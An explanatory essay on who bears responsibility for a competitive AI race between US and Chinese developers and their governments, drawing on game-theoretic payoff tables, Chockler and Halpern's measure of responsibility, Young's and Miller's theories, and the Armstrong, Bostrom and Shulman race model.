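# Who is responsible for an AI race: the leader, the followers or the governments that leave it unregulated?

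## Who leads, who follows, and what is each accused of?

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gains by reaching more capable artificial intelligence before its rivals, and can go faster by taking less care. Care means time-consuming work such as testing a model before anyone relies on it, guarding it against theft, and checking that it pursues the goals its makers intended (known as alignment). The main competitors are American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a group of Chinese companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The American and Chinese governments also compete. Whoever has the most capable AI at any time is the leader, those trying to catch up are followers, and the highest level of capability anyone has reached is the frontier.

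In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. But Connor Martin, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies and had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). President Trump responded to the calls for restraint by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump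 downplays the need to check AI development*).

Three charges are in play here, and each has its own accusers.

One accusation against the leader is that it sets the pace everyone else has to match. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), induces others to race there too. Anthropic defends itself by saying that a company at the front can show that responsible practices are workable, and that competition for staff and customers then spreads them. thezvi grants that this happens, but replies that a company could set the same example from second place.

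Others blame the follower, whose pursuit takes away the leader's room to be careful. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts"; 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as an example of the case against slowing down. Amodei similarly argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. But people can blame the follower almost regardless of how far behind it is. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Some Chinese experts accuse the United States instead. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who think that both American camps, those who would slow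 down and those who would not, want above all to contain China.

Government is accused of inaction. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes a president who favours minimal regulation and a divided and inactive Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whom Qi also reports, said that companies can regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. The White House has obtained a set of voluntary standards from the companies, agreed in late September. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) sets these beside a survey of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent of whom thought AI was developing too quickly. The survey is evidence of public worry but does not establish that voters would back any particular rule, so it only partly undercuts a politician's claim that there is no mandate for one.

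### Why each competitor hurries

The developers' plea that they cannot slow down alone and the complaint against governments rest on the same reasoning, which is easier to check with numbers. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 to whichever gets there first. (The figures are invented; only their order matters.) If both take care, or both hurry, each wins half the time and so gains 50 on average. If only one hurries, it wins 80 per cent of the time. But each developer that hurries adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which A and B would lose 200 each, which is an average loss of 20 for each of them.

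| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B takes care, A gets 60 by hurrying and 50 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 10 by hurrying and 0 by taking care. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore hurry and get 10 each, although they would get 50 each if both took care. The bottom right-hand cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only its own. A game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma, the name Martin uses for the companies' view of their position. The payoffs also make the plea about slowing down alone precise. If A stops hurrying while B carries on, A falls from 10 to 0 and B rises from 10 to 60.

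An externality is a harm that an action does to others, and that the person acting therefore doesn't count. When A hurries, its expected prize rises by 30 and its own expected damage by 20, so it is 10 better off. B's expected damage also rises by 20, but A has no reason to count that. If A did, hurrying would leave it at minus 10, and it would stop. The table also leaves out everyone else, who would bear most of the loss in a disaster large enough to worry about. This is the basis of Coxon's complaint that the stake belongs to somebody else.

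A government regulator could change these payoffs by fining each developer 15 for hurrying. Against a careful rival, hurrying would then bring 45 and care 50; against a hurrying rival, hurrying would bring minus 5 and care 0. Both developers would take care, and neither would fall behind by doing so, because the rule binds both. On these numbers, a legislature that declines to impose the fine leaves each developer 40 worse off and leaves outsiders exposed to a danger they did not choose. The fine works only if the regulator can tell hurrying from care and has authority over both competitors. The US government has that authority over Anthropic and OpenAI, but not over DeepSeek.

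How far the dilemma in the table excuses a developer depends on how much the developer thinks it would lose in a disaster. Hurrying raises A's expected prize by 30, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to A's expected damage, which means A must stand to lose less than 300 in a disaster. A developer convinced that it would lose more than three times the prize should take care even if its rival does not, so it cannot use the dilemma as an excuse. It could answer that its own hurrying adds much less than ten points to the danger, since a rival would build the same system a few months later anyway. That may be right, but it is a claim about what rivals would do, and it needs evidence that the table does not contain. The table also gives no reason to blame the leader more than the follower, or the reverse, because A and B are interchangeable in it and neither starts ahead.

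### Who is ahead at the end of 2026

In the actual race somebody does start ahead, but seldom stays there for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks, according to the Epoch figures in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

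That count is of models, so it overstates how often the lead passed from one company to another. The first five entries in Epoch AI's table of record-setting models since September 2024 are o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. All except Gemini 2.5 Pro are OpenAI's. The lead changed companies only twice in that stretch, to Google at the end of March 2025 and back to OpenAI sixteen days later. Google's margin was also thin. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3, which overlaps the intervals of the OpenAI models before and after it. Some changes of leader may therefore be only measurement noise.

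In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released another round of flagship models within ten days of one another, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At the end of October, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its composite index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Google's best model had 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the companies in the same order, but with new models and a closer third. Claude Fable 5.2 was first, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with about 62 points and Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable's score as 65 and describes its release as Anthropic taking the lead from Google. But by TecAdmin's dates Fable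 came out a day before Carbon, so it is doubtful that Google ever led between the two rankings.

Which company leads depends on the measure. In the last full week of November, Google held the first three places on Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and no OpenAI model was in the overall top ten (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). That same week, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of work in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. The results are compatible because Arena records what users like, while GDPx tests specialised professional tasks. The leader can also vary within a single index. GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index with 166 points against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it by three points on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads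 on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Anthropic has the best claim to be the leading company at the end of 2026 because it heads the broadest recent comparison, but a rival could reasonably dispute that. All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a stronger one that it has not released.

The order is much steadier between states. On 20 November, Trump named the United States first and China second, then said "There really is no third place," in remarks quoted in the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Estimates of the gap agree fairly well. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes on AI risk, finds that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*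 puts the gap at six to seven months. Amodei gives a wider range, writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The gap may soon grow. The Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that new American controls have already led Tencent to warn of slower training, and that smaller Chinese developers are worse placed.

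ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs, reuse methods that others have already proved, and get access to American chips. If that is right, the leader is partly causing the pursuit that it gives as its reason for hurrying.

A company's role also depends on whether the race is between companies or countries. OpenAI trails Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index, but it is based in the country that leads. Moonshot has the highest-placed Chinese model in Arena's overall ranking, but that model is 22nd in the world. The same act can therefore draw both the accusations made against leaders and those made against followers. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it was closing on a domestic rival and helping to keep the American frontier ahead of China's.

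How much a delay sets a company back also depends on the rival, so a company that says it cannot slow down should be asked which rival it means. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in late November Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks to the main training run of Anthropic's next model. He called this very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is nearly as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index, but less than a quarter of the Chinese lag of six and a half months.

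### Causing the danger and having to act

People in this dispute often slide between two meanings of "Who is responsible?" One is who caused the danger, and so is to blame or liable for it. Philosophers call this backward-looking responsibility, and the evidence for it is in the record of who released what, when, and how carefully. The other is who must act now to change the conditions that produce the danger. This is forward-looking responsibility, and it depends largely on who has the power to change them.

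The party to blame for a race may not be the one with the power to help. In the payoff table, the regulator never hurries and adds nothing to the chance of disaster, yet only it can raise both developers' payoffs from 10 to 50. A company that did a great deal to start a race and then fell behind may carry much of the blame but have little power left to help, because nobody would notice if it slowed down.

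Coxon mainly accuses the companies of taking risks with other people's lives. A company that replies that government ought to regulate may be right, but it has not answered the accusation about its own conduct. ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China is about what Washington can do, and does not settle who made regulation necessary. Executives who agree that AI development should slow disagree about who should slow it. In UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei appeals to Congress for binding law that could block dangerous models, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman ask for industry-wide safety rules without explaining what role government would have or what would happen to a company that broke them.

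## What makes someone responsible for a harm that nobody produces alone?

A developer accused of endangering people can answer that a rival would have built the same system a few months later. If so, its decision seems to have made no difference, and it is odd to blame anyone for such a decision. But every competitor can say the same about its rivals, so if this is a good answer, the race could end in a disaster that nobody caused.

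The answer relies on the counterfactual test of causation, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test suits most ordinary cases but fails when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose two companies release AI models with the same dangerous flaw on the same day, and either release is enough to cause a disaster. If the first company had not released its model, the second company's model would still have caused the disaster, so by this test the first release was not a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second release, so the test implies that neither company caused the disaster, although the two companies plainly did.

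In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) repair the test by counting the fewest other things that would have to change for one person's action to become decisive. If that number is N, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so N is 0 and each has degree 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote could reverse the result, so each supporter has degree 1/6. Anyone whose action was not a cause has degree 0.

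The same calculation applies to an AI race. Suppose a disaster happens if at least three developers skip their safety tests.

| Developers that skip tests | Others that must change before one is decisive | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 3 | 1/4 |

The presence of other culprits lowers a developer's degree of responsibility but never brings it to zero. The degrees do not add up to one. Three developers have a total of 3, and six have a total of 1.5. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later restatement of the measure, warns that it does not behave like a probability. The measure therefore cannot be used to split a bill among the developers. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can be used for this because it divides a total among everyone who contributed to it. The measure also has the awkward consequence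 that a sixth developer that skips its tests cuts the degree of the other five from 1/3 to 1/4, even though it makes nobody safer.

American tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, avoids this. As Chockler and Halpern point out, a wrongdoer's legal responsibility does not shrink because somebody else also caused the injury, and if one of two wrongdoers has no money, the victim can recover the full sum from the other. That seems the better rule for deciding what a developer owes, since a company should not be able to reduce that amount by pointing to its rivals. N is still informative, because it is the number of rivals that would also have to hold back before a developer's own restraint prevented anything.

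The usual excuse in the AI race is that a rival would have acted later, which differs slightly from two releases on the same day. In Chockler and Halpern's example of such a case, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model that includes only who threw, the children are alike and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a model that also includes whose rock hit, Billy's throw was not a cause, so his degree is 0. Suzy's degree is then 1 if we may consider a case in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if his aim is so good that such a case is unreasonable.

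A developer that releases first is in Suzy's position. If its model causes a disaster in January, a rival that planned to release a similar model in April did not cause that disaster. The rival's plans are also less reliable than Billy's aim, because the rival might have run out of money, found the flaw or changed its mind. The more likely any of these was, the closer the first developer's degree of responsibility should be to 1. A disaster in April would also have been a different event, since people could have used the three months to prevent it.

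Blame also depends on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to bear, given the probabilities he or she assigned beforehand. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and none of them knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The man who fired it has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. A court may also ask what somebody ought to have known. A doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure may not know that the drug is dangerous, but a lawyer can argue that he should have found out.

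This definition also applies to actions that only raise the chance of harm, as careless AI development does. In another of their examples, a farmer's spraying raises his neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. One neighbour catches a cold that costs him $300. There is a one in three chance that the spraying caused it, which suggests that the farmer owes $100. In the invented race between A and B, each developer that hurries adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster. If both hurry and the disaster happens, each therefore has degree of blame 1/2.

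Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of their definition of responsibility. They write that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision also requires knowing what else he could have done. The same distinction applies to a developer that claims it must stay in front because a less careful company would otherwise take its place. Even if this claim about alternatives is true, it justifies what the developer did without making the developer any less a cause of the harm.

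### Young's case for going beyond blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that, for some harms, even carefully assigning blame would miss most of what is wrong. Her main example is the clothing industry. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes factories where the workers, mostly women and girls, work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons, often for less than the legal minimum wage. The American retailer J.C. Penney buys clothes from an importer, which deals with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hires a contractor, which divides the work among factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney alone has over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries.

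Everyone in this chain can blame somebody else. The factory owner says that competitors will undercut him if he pays more. The exporter has orders to fill at a low price, and the retailer does not own the factory. AI developers give the same excuse as the factory owner, and Young accepts part of it. She would still punish managers who break labour law or bosses who harass workers, but she doubts that punishment will change much, because for every factory that closes two more are likely to open.

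Punishing such people belongs to what Young calls the liability model, under which an agent is blamed or made to pay compensation for a harm caused by its voluntary and informed action. Under her alternative, the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process that produces the injustice has a responsibility, including shoppers who have broken no rule. Finding one party guilty does not clear the rest. A court takes normal business conditions for granted and looks for a departure from them, while Young asks whether the conditions themselves are acceptable. The contributors' responsibility is mainly to change the process from now on, which they can do only by acting together.

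People can act together through the state. Young reports the usual argument for labour standards, that a legal minimum lets a decent employer pay properly without fear that a less scrupulous one will undersell him. The same reasoning is behind having one rule for all AI developers. Young thinks governments in the United States have no excuse for failing to enforce labour standards, while some poor countries have a partial one because they compete with one another for foreign factories and cannot afford inspectors. A government that will not regulate AI for fear that another country will overtake it is claiming to be in the same position as those poor countries.

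Blame is more useful in the AI race than in the clothing trade. Young sets blame aside largely because nobody can trace the effect of one shopper or one firm among so many. But only a few companies can build frontier models, and their releases have dates and named executives behind them. It is harder to trace how far one company's release shortened another's testing, so Young's model is more useful there. Her notion of structural injustice also requires a process that puts some people under threat while giving others power or wealth. The AI race meets this condition if, as Coxon complains, the companies are gambling with other people's lives.

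Even for clothing, Young may have given up on liability too soon. In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald trace her pessimism to the counterfactual test, by which people are liable only if the harm would have been absent or smaller without what they did. They imagine ten people who push a rock down a hill onto a car when any five could have moved it. None of the ten was necessary, yet each can be liable for the damage. (By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each has degree 1/6, the same as a voter in the 11–0 election.) Barry and Macdonald argue that it is enough for liability that people could have foreseen the harm and avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice.

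The legal theorist Gunther Teubner has proposed two ways to hold firms liable when nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular firm. One is to make each firm pay according to its share of the network that did the damage. The other is to make firms liable for harm that results from their failure to coordinate. The second proposal would fit the situation of AI developers, who agree that the industry should slow down but wait for one another to begin. It would make their failure to negotiate a wrong in itself.

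### Young's four grounds

If everyone who takes part is responsible, a chief executive and a teenager buying a T-shirt share responsibility for the same harm, but Young did not think they should do the same things about it. According to the Carnegie Council's report of a talk she gave, she held that sharing responsibility does not mean bearing it equally. What people should do depends on four features of their position.

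One consideration is power, meaning influence over the process. A large brand can change a factory's conditions more easily than a shopper can. Another is privilege. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility for Justice*, a review of Young's posthumous book, explains that people who benefit from the process can usually change their habits without serious hardship. A third is interest, meaning having something at stake, which gives even the victims responsibility. Garment workers know most about their own conditions, and employers' schemes to monitor factories often fail when they leave the workers out. A fourth is collective ability, the capacity to get people to act together, which a trade union has and an isolated customer lacks.

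These are aids to judgement, and Young leaves people much discretion in using them. Barry and Macdonald think she leaves too much. They note that privilege could mean gaining from the process or being able to give it up easily, and different people may fit each meaning. Poor shoppers probably gain most from sweatshop clothes because they could not afford others, but for the same reason they are the least able to stop buying them. Power is also not necessarily easier to trace than causation, since working out who could change an industry is much the same task as working out who made it what it is.

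### Miller's grounds for a duty to repair

David Miller (2001), in *Distributing responsibilities*, asks who has a special duty to put things right when people are in trouble. He calls this duty remedial responsibility. It can fall on someone who caused the trouble, even innocently, or who is morally responsible for it, which requires that they intended the harm, foresaw it or were negligent. It can also fall on someone who is merely able to help without unreasonable sacrifice, or who has community ties with the victims, such as family, work or nationality. Miller treats these as links of varying strength, none of which always takes priority. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, took up the same problem for the climate, where treaties give states "common but differentiated responsibilities".

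Miller's capacity is similar to Young's power, but Miller's list also covers past conduct, which none of Young's four grounds does. A company that once behaved recklessly and has since lost its influence still bears some responsibility under Miller's first two grounds. Miller's capacity can also apply to bystanders, such as a country that has no AI industry but could host talks between those that do, whereas Young gives responsibility only to those who take part in the process. This favours Miller's view, since it would be strange if a state that could easily reduce a grave danger had no duty to do so because it had stayed out of the race.

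Only Young's list includes victims and beneficiaries, and only Miller's includes community. Young criticises Miller for confining obligations of justice to members of the same nation. In her view, they arise wherever people's actions shape one another's lives, even across borders.

Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's use of several grounds may let states that were at fault for causing suffering escape the duty to repair it. This can happen if another state has a stronger link, for instance because it is much richer. The objection is serious if the state with the duty must pay for the repair, but weaker if a capable state may act first and charge the guilty one afterwards, which is often sensible in an emergency. Nobody could repair an AI disaster that killed most people, so for AI the duty has to be to reduce the danger beforehand.

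### Can a neglected duty turn into blame?

Responsibility in Young's sense is forward-looking and carries no blame. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, objects that this excuses people who fail to act. Someone who has a duty to help change an unjust process and does nothing for years has surely done wrong, but under a purely forward-looking theory he would still have the duty and never be blamed for neglecting it.

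Barry and Macdonald press the same point by asking what Young would say, twenty years on, about people who could have helped and did not. If she no longer holds the failure against them, they had little reason to act, but if she does, her model comes close to the liability model she wanted to supplement. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes the related argument that Young's approach plays down the American people's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war.

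Young accepted that people who do too little, or act ineffectively, deserve criticism. But she did not explain clearly how such criticism differs from blame, and if it has no consequences, it hardly answers the objection. Her other defence was that blame gets in the way of cooperation, because people who feel blamed become defensive and look for somebody else to accuse. Barry and Macdonald reply that campaigners against sweatshops loudly blamed Nike and similar companies, and that this helped to rouse ordinary consumers. Some of the companies then joined schemes such as the Fair Labor Association, in which clothing firms work together on factory conditions. These schemes fell well short of solving the problem, but they are evidence against the idea that blame rules out cooperation.

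The best reply concedes most of Nussbaum's point. A defender of Young can say that the duty arises without fault, but that neglecting it is a fault. A new chief executive who inherits a company in financial trouble did not cause the trouble, but shareholders can rightly blame her if she ignores it. This reply keeps Young's central claim, that taking part is enough to create the responsibility, and gives up only the claim that blame never follows. It must also limit blame to people who had a reasonable opportunity to act. By that standard, a garment worker who would lose her job for complaining has not neglected her duty, but an AI company has if it could have proposed terms to its rivals and never did.

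### Applying the grounds to the AI race

The leader and the follower are both causally responsible, since the leader's model may do the damage and the follower's pursuit gives the leader a reason to hurry. Whether governments are also causally responsible depends on what counts as a cause. If a law would have prevented the disaster, its absence was a cause by the counterfactual test. Miller uses a narrower notion, in which a cause must stand out because it was unusual or deliberate. A legislature that has not yet regulated a new technology does not stand out much, but one that voted down a bill to regulate it would.

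Moral responsibility depends on foresight and on the available alternatives. Executives who warn in public about the dangers of AI cannot claim that they did not foresee them, and governments have heard the same warnings. A leader with a comfortable margin could take more care and still stay ahead, an option that a follower does not have. In late 2026 the margin between American companies was too thin for this to make one much more responsible than another. An individual legislator may say that one vote would not have passed a law. Developers make the same kind of excuse, and the 11–0 election shows why it fails for both.

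If responsibility depends on power, it falls most clearly on government, which alone can bind every developer within its borders at once. The runner-up also has more power than its position suggests. If the leader will not slow down without some assurance that its closest rival will also hold back, only that rival can give it. A company a year behind cannot offer a comparable assurance.

Privilege points to the leader if it means gaining from the race. But if it means being able to slow down without ruin, it may point to Google, which trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in November's rankings but has a large advertising business to support it.

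The public has the most at stake, including people in countries with no frontier developer and no vote in Washington or Beijing, so interest does not single out the leader, the followers or the governments. Employees of AI companies are in something like the garment workers' position, because they know better than outsiders how carefully their companies work. Coxon did roughly what Young would ask of employees when he resigned and accused both his former employers.

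The AI race differs most from the clothing trade in collective ability. Nordstrom, another American retailer, has over 50,000 contractors and subcontractors, whereas the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slowdown within a day of one another. "We cannot do it alone" is therefore a weaker excuse for an AI company than for a factory owner. However, competition law may restrict what rivals can agree to, and a company that meets this obstacle can fairly ask the government to remove it.

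Community gives each government a special duty to its own citizens, but it does not determine whether regulating AI or winning the race would serve them better. It also gives the US government no special duty to a person in Kenya whom an American model puts at risk. Her claim on that government has to rest on its power over the company that built the model, or on any part American policy played in creating the danger.

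## In a race, whose choices set the level of danger?

The two developers in the invented race between A and B were interchangeable, so the example could not show how much of the danger comes from the leader and how much from the follower. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race in which some developers start ahead of others. Its model is simple enough to work through by hand, and several later models of AI races build on it.

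Each developer has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins by building the first truly powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. Only the winner's s counts here, because the other developers never finish. For example, if a developer with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety of 0.6, its score is 0.3, and if it wins there is a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

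How much safety a developer will give up depends on how it feels about losing. Armstrong and colleagues give a developer's own safe success a value of 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe success 1 − e, where e is the developer's enmity towards its rivals. A developer with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests an enmity close to 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think like this might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

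Enmity measures how bad a developer thinks losing would be compared with a disaster, so it falls as the developer's fear of disaster rises. Suppose a company values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at minus 4. Losing is then four-fifths of the way up from disaster to victory, so the company's enmity is only 0.2, even if it badly wants to win. An executive who says that AI could kill everyone, but who races as if enmity were close to 1, must think that a competitor's safe success would be nearly as bad as everyone dying.

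### When everyone can see the ranking

Suppose first that all developers know one another's capabilities. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, but if it takes too much care, the runner-up will overtake it.

If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses a safety of s, the runner-up can overtake only by taking less care, with a safety of at most s − Δ. A safe win is worth 1, so the runner-up's expected payoff from overtaking is also at most s − Δ. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). Overtaking is better when s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), or equivalently when s is more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety of exactly Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

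For example, if the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, overtaking would have been worth 0.3 and letting the leader win only 0.25.

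In this version of the model the leader always wins, so only its AI can cause a disaster. The runner-up builds nothing, but the size of the risk depends on how close it is to the leader. If the runner-up halves the gap, the leader's safety also falls by half. A third developer further back has no effect, because it would have to give up even more safety to get in front.

The runner-up affects the leader only because it is ready to cut corners on safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which extends the model, shows that the runner-up plans a level of safety equal to 1 − e times the leader's, where e is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 1, it plans no precautions at all. The runner-up never carries out this plan, because it loses, but the leader has to allow for it.

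With a gap of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent when enmity is 1, 60 per cent when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between competitors, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They give every developer the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the runner-up's. The leader's carelessness therefore depends on how much the runner-up dreads the leader's victory, and the leader has some control over that. A leader that credibly promised to share the benefits of winning could slow down more safely. One that talked of using AI to dominate its rivals would make slowing down riskier, and would be partly to blame for their pursuit.

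### Would someone worse win if the leader stopped?

Leaders often defend themselves by saying that if they stopped, a less careful developer would win. Two examples, with invented figures that do not come from Armstrong and colleagues, show when this is true in the model. Each has three developers and an enmity of 1, so the leader's safety equals its lead. The developers' capabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 in the close race, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in the race with a clear lead.

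| Who competes | Risk in the close race | Risk in the race with a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 80% | 60% |
| All but the leader | 60% | 90% |
| All but the runner-up | 40% | 50% |
| All but the third developer | 80% | 60% |

The defence is false in the close race, because if the leader withdraws, the runner-up is 0.4 ahead of its nearest pursuer, twice the margin the leader had, and can take more care. It is true when the leader has a clear lead, because its withdrawal then leaves two developers only 0.1 apart and raises the risk from 60 to 90 per cent.

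In general, the leader's withdrawal raises the risk only if the runner-up is closer to the third developer than to the leader. This holds at any level of enmity, unless both gaps are wide enough for complete safety. The runner-up can never defend staying in the race by saying that its withdrawal would raise the risk, because the leader's margin over the next developer can only grow when the runner-up leaves. The third developer can truthfully say that its withdrawal would change nothing.

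The "someone worse" in this defence can be a company with the same values as the current leader, because all three developers in the model share the same values and the new leader takes less care only because its pursuer is closer. So Anthropic, for example, could not establish the defence just by showing that it is more conscientious than OpenAI. It would also have to consider how close Google is to OpenAI. A difference in conscientiousness would matter too, but the model does not include one.

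The Artificial Analysis scores from late 2026 show how quickly the answer can change. At the end of October, OpenAI was much closer to Anthropic than Google was to OpenAI. If we treat the scores as the capabilities in the model, Anthropic withdrawing would have made the race safer. Three weeks later, Google was slightly closer to OpenAI than OpenAI was to Anthropic, so Anthropic withdrawing would have made the race more dangerous. A company that relied on this defence in October would therefore have had to check it again in November. The scores are far too rough to settle the matter, though, especially when the margins differ by a single point.

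Even when the defence is true, it justifies only staying in the race. A leader should still try to reduce its rivals' enmity and propose terms that would let everyone slow down.

### When capabilities are secret

Companies do not publish everything they have built. Armstrong and colleagues also consider developers that know their own capability and the number of competitors, but not how capable those competitors are. The researchers assume that every level of capability up to some maximum is equally likely.

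A developer in this position weighs the chance of overtaking a slightly stronger rival against the added danger if it would have won anyway. With n developers, the best choice for one with capability x is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With three developers and an enmity of 1, this is a third of the developer's capability. In the close race the leader plans a safety of 0.3, the runner-up 0.23 and the third developer 0.1. The weaker developers plan to take more risk, but their corner-cutting never makes up for their lack of capability, so the strongest still wins. A weak developer wins only if all the others are weaker still.

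When capabilities are secret, the risk is 70 per cent in both examples, because the leader has the same capability in each and cannot see how close the runner-up is. Compared with public capabilities, secrecy lowers the risk in the close race from 80 to 70 per cent and raises it in the race with a clear lead from 60 to 70 per cent.

Secrecy also changes how much each follower adds to the danger. The leader now reacts only to the number of rivals, not to the runner-up's actual position. If either follower withdrew and the leader knew, the risk would fall to 55 per cent. The third developer's presence is now as harmful as the runner-up's, although its chance of winning is no better than before.

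Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all the capabilities that developers might have. For two developers with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 3, their formulas give a risk of 30 per cent if capabilities are public and 15 per cent if they are private. The risk is higher when capabilities are public because one close rival is enough to make the leader careless, whereas when they are private the danger comes from a winner with low capability, which is possible only if every developer has low capability. If the developers do not know even their own capability, the risk is zero, because neither has any evidence that cutting corners would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern "the curse of too much information". However, public information can be safer than private when enmity is lower and capability matters little.

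Emery-Xu and colleagues found a larger exception by adding luck. In the 2013 model, the developer with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Their model has two competing states, and the one with the lower score can still win, though this becomes less likely as a parameter called decisiveness rises. A state with a lead of 0.2 in score wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20.

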